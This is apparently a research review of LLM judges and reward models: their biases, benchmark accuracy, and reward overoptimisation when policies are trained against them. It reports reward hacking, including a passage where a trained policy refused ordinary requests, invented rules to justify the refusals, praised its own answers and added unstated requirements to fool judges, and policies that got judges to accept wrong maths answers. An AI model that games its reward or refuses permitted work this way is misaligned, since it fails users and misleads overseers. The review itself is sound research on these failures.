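In LitBench, Fein, Russo and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories. Their experiment supports this only for reasoning learned from another model, whose judgments may differ from those of Reddit users. They did not test a judge trained on its own reasoning, although Mahan and colleagues had already found that a judge can do worse with GPT-4's reasoning than with its own.

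They did show how much the choice of pairs matters. Small scalar models trained on 395,000 and 1.03 million less carefully selected pairs levelled off at 65% and 70%, below a model trained on the 43,827 more carefully selected ones. The model trained on 1.03 million pairs also strongly preferred longer stories.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict LitBench. It reports that reasoning judges scored 81.8% and scalar reward models 52.7% on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. But the 81.8% is the English score of a single version of RM-R1. Two other versions, built on language models that had already learned to reason, scored 56.8% and 62.5%, while the best scalar model scored 62.6%. One of the four scalar models was made for mathematics, and its English scores match those of another scalar model in seven of eight genres, which looks like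 a copying error.

Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning and accuracy among 14 general-purpose models that had no training as judges. OpenAI's o3 got 48.1% of the English pairs right, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, got 68.7%, so reasoning alone cannot explain the one high score.

### Which tasks gain from reasoning?

Some language models can answer with or without a reasoning stage, which lets researchers compare the two with the same weights. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

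| Category | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Harder chat | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

Safety gained least from reasoning. Giving the 4-billion-parameter model a written rubric instead of letting it reason raised its safety score to 95.3%, probably because judging a refusal depends on knowing the policy in detail.

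The gain on harder chat questions is surprising because reasoning lowered the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' larger judge on such questions. But they compared that judge with a model trained to judge without reasoning, while Qwen3 with reasoning switched off has no special training to do so. The on/off comparison may therefore overstate how much reasoning would add to a trained reward model.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison on three benchmarks with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The gains from reasoning were again largest in mathematics and code, but small and sometimes negative on safety and knowledge questions. In the cases they examined, reasoning helped when a judge had to verify something and hurt when it led the judge to consider irrelevant factors.

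Scalar models also score higher overall on long texts in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), though generative models score higher on mathematical reasoning. *RMGAP* (2026) reports that a generative verifier's accuracy fell from 65.7% on reasoning tasks to 62.4% on writing, while a scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 model's rose from 65.9% to 67.7%.

### Biases that shrink

Jayarao and colleagues also changed one cue at a time and counted how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict. The figures are percentages:

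| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers swap places | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| A note claims that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| A note names an answer's author | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| A note gives the author's demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| An irrelevant remark about the author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| The worse answer becomes wordier | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Much of the improvement came from questions with checkable answers. Consistency after swapping the order of the answers rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on mathematics and code, but stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat. On harder chat questions, the reasoning judge still changed 28% of its verdicts when the worse answer became wordier.

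These figures mix bias with chance, because an unsure judge may change its verdict even when nothing else changes. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by sending the original prompt twice:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition.

If a cue changes 16 verdicts in 100 and rerunning the judge without it changes 10, the excess is 6. Jayarao and colleagues did not subtract the changes that occur on rerunning, so some of the improvement they report may only mean that the reasoning judge's verdicts varied less between runs.

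Lukassen and colleagues compared seven judges that write a short explanation before the verdict with eight models that return only a probability for each option. All eight probability-only models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, but the explaining judges from 2026 rarely did. Several of the eight also sided with an alleged majority or with an answer supposedly written by a famous model. The two groups also differ in training, so the explanations may not be the cause of these differences.

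Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, used two closer pairs. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 that learned to reason from R1's outputs. They added false claims in favour of wrong answers, using four sets of preference pairs and multiple-choice questions in four subjects. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from their results:

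| False claim | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion, preference pairs | −36.5 | −27.8 | −32.5 | −20.5 |
| Expert opinion, preference pairs | −0.8 | +3.0 | −0.3 | +2.5 |
| Expert opinion, factual questions | −13.8 | −19.8 | −22.0 | −11.3 |

Both reasoning models tested by Wang, Lou and colleagues resisted majority opinion better than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the researchers say reasoning models are no more robust to it. Both still lost a lot of accuracy, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, lost only about 7 points, so the choice of model mattered more than reasoning did.

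They also say that reasoning models prefer whichever answer comes last. DeepSeek-R1 was on average 11 points more accurate when the better answer came second, but the gap was about 35 points for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Reasoning seems to have reduced a preference that both models share.

### Biases that persist

The results for expert opinion were mixed. On factual questions, a false expert claim reduced accuracy less for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, but more for R1-70B than for Llama 3.3. The measurements are noisy: R1-70B's accuracy on unaltered mathematics questions ranged from 37% to 57% between tests. Still, R1-70B lost 32 points in history and 26 in psychology, subjects where a judge that does not know the answer can hardly work it out. In one chemistry example, DeepSeek-R1 first judged correctly, then changed its judgement to match the cited authority.

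*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a related weakness in how three Claude models and Qwen3-32B assess sources. Sources that described a plausible method influenced the models about equally whether the statistics were valid or impossible, and turning reasoning on did not correct this.

Length and formatting have also proved hard to remove. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and had a language model add a cue to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. For other cues, they changed the order of the answers or added a claim about them. The table shows what share of each judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong, in per cent:

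| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi-K2, no reasoning stage | Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| Attractive formatting | 17.6 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 20.4 |
| Citations | 10.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Confident tone | 11.6 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| Majority opinion | 15.1 | 8.8 | 22.6 | – |
| Worse answer placed first | 7.9 | 9.1 | 25.4 | – |

The scalar model scores each answer separately, so the last two tests do not apply to it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces bias, but across the 12 biases they tested, the non-reasoning Kimi-K2 was about as robust (12.4%) as DeepSeek-R1 (11.8%) and o4-mini (12.3%). The reasoning models did much better on position and majority opinion, and worse on length. These differences may not come from reasoning, because the models are not matched pairs. The position test detects only a preference for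 the first answer, so it would miss DeepSeek-R1's preference for the second.

Formatting may now bias judges more than position does. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Position made almost no difference. However, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Two summaries of the same text may be so similar in quality that little besides their order distinguishes them.

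A judge's explanation rarely reveals such a bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. The judges were ordinary chat models that gave a short reason with each verdict. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but none of its reasons mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B's choices shifted by similar amounts on factual questions (32 points) and stories (29 points), although 57% of its reasons mentioned the dates on factual questions and 5% did on stories.

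### Text that looks like reasoning

Wang, Lou and colleagues also found a bias that nobody had described before. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, DeepSeek models chose the second answer more often. The researchers suggest that the models treat the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 reacted the same way, so a model can have this bias without a separate reasoning stage. Zhou and colleagues found the effect in every judge they tested this way. It reversed 11.4% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts and 8.7% of Kimi-K2's.

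Longer passages of reasoning can mislead a judge too. In one test in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged whether answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 were correct. About 36% were. The judge accepted 63.8% when it saw the answers alone and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%.

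## What happens when a policy is trained against the judge

A benchmark tests a judge on answers collected beforehand. During training, the policy supplies the answers, and it learns to write more of whatever the judge scores highly. A kind of answer that the judge badly overrates may be rare in the benchmark but still come to make up most of the policy's output.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Under the usual training objective, with its divergence penalty of weight β, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

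π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the judge wrongly gives a reward of 9 to 1% of the reference policy's answers, and correctly gives 6 to the rest. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an overrated answer by e^6, or about 403, which raises the share of such answers from 1% to 80%. In a benchmark built from pairs of the original answers, only 2% of pairs would contain an overrated one. Correcting the judge's mistake would therefore raise its benchmark accuracy by two points at most.

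### How the true score rises and then falls

Researchers had often seen this effect, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated it as a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They trained scalar reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this judge. They then optimised a policy against each scalar model and had the gold judge score the results.

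The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the trained reward model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The change in gold score then follows

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-N sampling, and R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after sampling up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

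Larger reward models and more preference pairs raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. A penalty on divergence stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would have, so it did not help in these experiments.

Simple random errors cannot explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in the score is real, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Some of the reward model's errors must therefore behave differently. Shortcuts are an obvious candidate because they fail most on the answers that exploit them.

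Aouad and colleagues, who derived the limit on how much extra comparisons can help, tested it by best-of-N sampling and by reweighting existing answers with the formula at the start of this section. Both methods use only answers that the original policy already writes. The researchers leave tests with a trained policy to future work.

### Judges that accept wrong sums

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so an experiment does not need a gold judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judges received each problem and solution but not the correct answer. They wrote no reasons, and the reward came from how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was right.

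The table shows what happened to the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters, over 150 steps of GRPO. The figures are percentages of its answers to new problems:

| Judge | Accepted by the judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four points during training. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy did not reliably improve even with direct rewards, but its accuracy did not collapse as it had with the weaker judges.

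The better a judge was at telling right solutions from wrong ones before the policy was trained against it, the less the policy tended to fool it by the end (rank correlation −0.69). But even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong solutions. One of these was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A judge that wrote out the sum would probably have noticed the error, but Wang tested only judges that output a verdict and nothing else.

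### Judges that copied the gold judge's reasoning

It is harder to test whether reasoning judges do better when no program can check the answers. Image generators trained against RationalRewards improved, but that study did not include a matching judge that gave no reasons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, made a closer comparison. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9.

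The team used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models. The verdict-only judges learned to predict the score alone. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning along with its score, and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. This second stage mainly stopped them from rambling or breaking the required format.

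Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train policies built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Most of the policies ended up with nearly the highest possible score from their own judge. The gold judge's scores on 1,000 new requests were very different. In the table, agreement measures how closely each judge matched the gold judge on a fixed test set, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for chance:

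| Judge | Size | Agreement | Policies according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Verdict-only, given rubrics by the gold judge | 14B | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, trained by GRPO alone | 4B | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, trained by GRPO alone | 8B | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, copied from the gold judge | 4B | 85.9 | High scores |
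| Reasoning, copied from the gold judge | 8B | 89.3 | High scores |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge did, but policies trained with the reasoning judge got far higher scores from the gold judge. Agreement on fixed answers therefore cannot explain the difference. Neither a larger verdict-only judge nor a penalty on divergence prevented the gold score from falling, though the larger judge delayed the fall.

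Giving the verdict-only judges a rubric for each request, written by the gold judge, did not stop policies from learning to exploit them. This was true even of the 14-billion-parameter judge, whose agreement rose above that of any reasoning judge in the table. Reasoning judges that had never seen the gold judge's reasoning failed in the same way, although the one with 4 billion parameters was less than one point behind the successful judge in agreement.

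Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason at three levels of effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each. The resulting judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained against the judge with the shortest reasoning hacked it most severely, and those trained against the judge with the longest reasoning did best overall. Reasoning length may not be the only cause, because the judge with the shortest reasoning also had fewer training examples and agreed with the gold judge much less (79.9). Judge size also mattered. When the reasoning judge had only 1.7 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores eventually fell, though less than with a verdict-only judge of the same size.

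### What the high scores rewarded

The policies trained against the successful judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their gold scores rose sharply. To see what the policies had learned, Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. It had stopped helping users and instead refused ordinary requests, made up rules to justify the refusals, and added text that praised its own answers.

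The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even though its instructions were to mark down any answer designed to win a high score. Rewriting the instructions to target this behaviour did not solve the problem.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on the same questions and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard questions, almost level with OpenAI's o3 (86.8%). It had also learned to mislead the judge, partly by adding requirements the user never stated.

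So policies trained against the reasoning judges still hacked the reward. But these judges, unlike the verdict-only ones, kept agreeing with the gold judge on answers very different from those in their training data. A policy trained against a verdict-only judge could exploit mistakes that the gold judge did not share, while one trained against a reasoning judge had to find answers that both judges overrated, and it found them. A plausible explanation is that the smaller judges had copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, but the experiments do not test this.

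### More accurate judges that trained weaker writers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got nearly the opposite result with short stories. For their gold judge, they trained a verdict-only model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of stories from LitBench, the collection of Reddit stories labelled by upvotes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used it to relabel about 22,000 other pairs, on which they trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

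The verdict-only judges learned to predict the gold judge's verdicts through supervised training. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts but gave them no reasoning to copy. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judge did on new pairs of human-written stories.

Raychev and colleagues then trained policies by online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two new stories for a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the DPO loss moves the policy towards it. Unlike in ordinary DPO, the judge sees new kinds of story as the policy changes. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and they turned the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

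The table shows how far the best policy trained against a verdict-only judge was ahead of the best one trained against a reasoning judge of the same size:

| Policy | Judge | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
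| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judge led in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for its lead is entirely above zero. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. But the intervals reflect only uncertainty about the recorded comparisons, not variation between training runs. Each policy comes from a single run, and a second might have given a different lead.

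Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more of their gains. On average, they ended 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the gold rating fell from 803 to 502 between steps 320 and 460, while the reasoning judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972. By the end, this policy had fallen behind one trained against the same language model before that model had any training as a judge.

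A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs and the one from step 300 on 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better policy. This was a separate, smaller experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

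### How far to trust the gold judge's ratings

Raychev and colleagues used a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to compare the best policies in two of the settings. It preferred the verdict-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, interval 41.7% to 63.1%), which is inconclusive. The Elo leads in those settings imply that the gold judge would prefer that policy about three times in four, so the second judge's preference was probably weaker, if it had one at all.

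The stories are another reason for caution. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the best stories from the policy trained against the verdict-only judge began with the same line. The policy trained against the reasoning judge also converged on a template, though it repeated fewer lines. The gold judge learned from comparisons of stories by many different Reddit users, which would not have taught it to penalise a writer who opens every story the same way.

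### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | Qwen3-32B trained on Reddit votes, verdict-only |
| Training of verdict-only judges | Supervised, on the gold judge's scores | Supervised, on the gold judge's verdicts |
| Training of reasoning judges | Gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
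| Domain | General requests | Short stories |
| Policy algorithm | GRPO | Online DPO |
| Better policies, according to the gold judge | From reasoning judges | From verdict-only judges in 7 of 8 settings |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because in both studies reasoning judges trained by GRPO alone did poorly when researchers trained policies against them. Raychev and colleagues hypothesise that such judges learn reasoning that supports the right verdicts on familiar answers but becomes unreliable as the policy changes. That would fit the earlier finding that rewarding only the verdict can make a judge's reasons worse, but neither study measured reasoning quality during policy training.

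It is unclear whether copied reasoning would have changed the result for stories, because the gold judge there wrote no reasoning to copy. Raychev and colleagues did train a 4-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, but it agreed with the gold judge on only 64.7% of pairs, compared with 83.2% after GRPO. They did not use this judge to train a policy.

Another possible explanation is that a gold judge favours policies trained by judges like itself. The gold judge that reasons gave the highest ratings to policies trained by judges that had copied its reasoning, and the verdict-only gold judge favoured those trained by verdict-only judges from its own model family. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results but say they have not tested it. Extending it to both studies is an inference. One could test it by training both kinds of judge on labels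 from each kind of gold judge, then asking people to compare the resulting policies, which neither study did.

### What happens when the judge stops reasoning

*RRC* also compares reasoning judges with scalar models, but uses human labels instead of a gold judge. The reasoning judges learned from HelpSteer3's labels and written feedback, while the scalar models learned from the labels alone. The reasoning judges were clearly better at ranking pairs of answers on two benchmarks, but most of this advantage disappeared when the team trained policies against both kinds of model.

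The usual way to get a reward from a judge of pairs is to compare each new answer with a reference answer and use the probability that the judge names the new one as better. *RRC* tried this with the judge's reasoning and without it. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks, calculated from its results, for policies that themselves reason before answering:

| Policy and judge | Scalar model | Judge with reasoning | Judge without reasoning | Judge with reasoning, counting wins |
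|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3B judge | 36.2 | 37.3 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8B judge | 37.0 | 36.9 | 37.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3B judge | 37.2 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 39.7 |

Removing the reasoning slightly raised the Llama policies' average scores and lowered the Qwen policy's by about two points. For policies that answer without reasoning first, the averages changed by half a point or less.

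*RRC* attributes this to the way the reward is calculated. Once a judge has argued for one answer, it is almost certain to name that answer as the better one. In a related test with a judge that rates one answer at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Such a reward hardly distinguishes a slightly better answer from a much better one, a difference the policy could learn from.

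The last column shows the paper's remedy, in which the judge compares the policy's eight answers to a prompt with one another and rewards each in proportion to the number of comparisons it wins. This raised the averages by 1.4 to 4.3 points over using the probability. The extra comparisons do not explain the gain, because giving the probability method as many judgements did not close the gap.

So a poor way of turning verdicts into rewards can hide the benefit of a good judge. But *RRC* did not test win-counting with a judge that had stopped reasoning, so the gain may not come from the reasoning at all. Language models also graded the three chat benchmarks, and the results on Arena-Hard-V2 show that a trained policy can badly mislead such a grader.

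### Choosing a judge by its benchmark score

Two judges that make the same number of mistakes on a benchmark can still have very different effects on a policy. Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each of the two judges they had found almost equally accurate: the untrained Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained against the Reward Reasoning Model collapsed.

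Both judges write reasons, so the presence of reasoning cannot explain the difference. Lai and colleagues report that the second judge gave wrong reasons for its correct verdicts much more often than the first, and that judges trained with supervised rationales produced better policies. But the two judges also differ in their language models and training, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

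The number of mistakes a judge makes is not enough to predict their effect on a policy trained with DPO. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability lead for the better answer in a pair, relative to the reference policy. The loss is −ln σ(βΔ) with the correct label and −ln σ(−βΔ) with the wrong one. As Raychev and colleagues note, the gradients of these losses differ by β∇Δ, which depends on the pair. A wrong label can therefore change the policy a lot for one pair and very little for another, but a benchmark counts each as one mistake.

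*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings are harmless or even helpful in policy-gradient training. It proposes measures of accuracy that account for the harm of each mistake. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A reward model's size can affect how easily a policy exploits it, which a benchmark score does not capture. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Benchmark scores were related to the overall quality of the reward models, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy, and the reward model's susceptibility to hacking mattered more.

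*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores were a good indication of how well a reward model would do in best-of-N sampling, where it chooses the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, a high score was necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depended on the training set-up. The paper advises developers to use the top-scoring model's recipe to train a reward model that fits their own policy, rather than download that model and train against it as it is.
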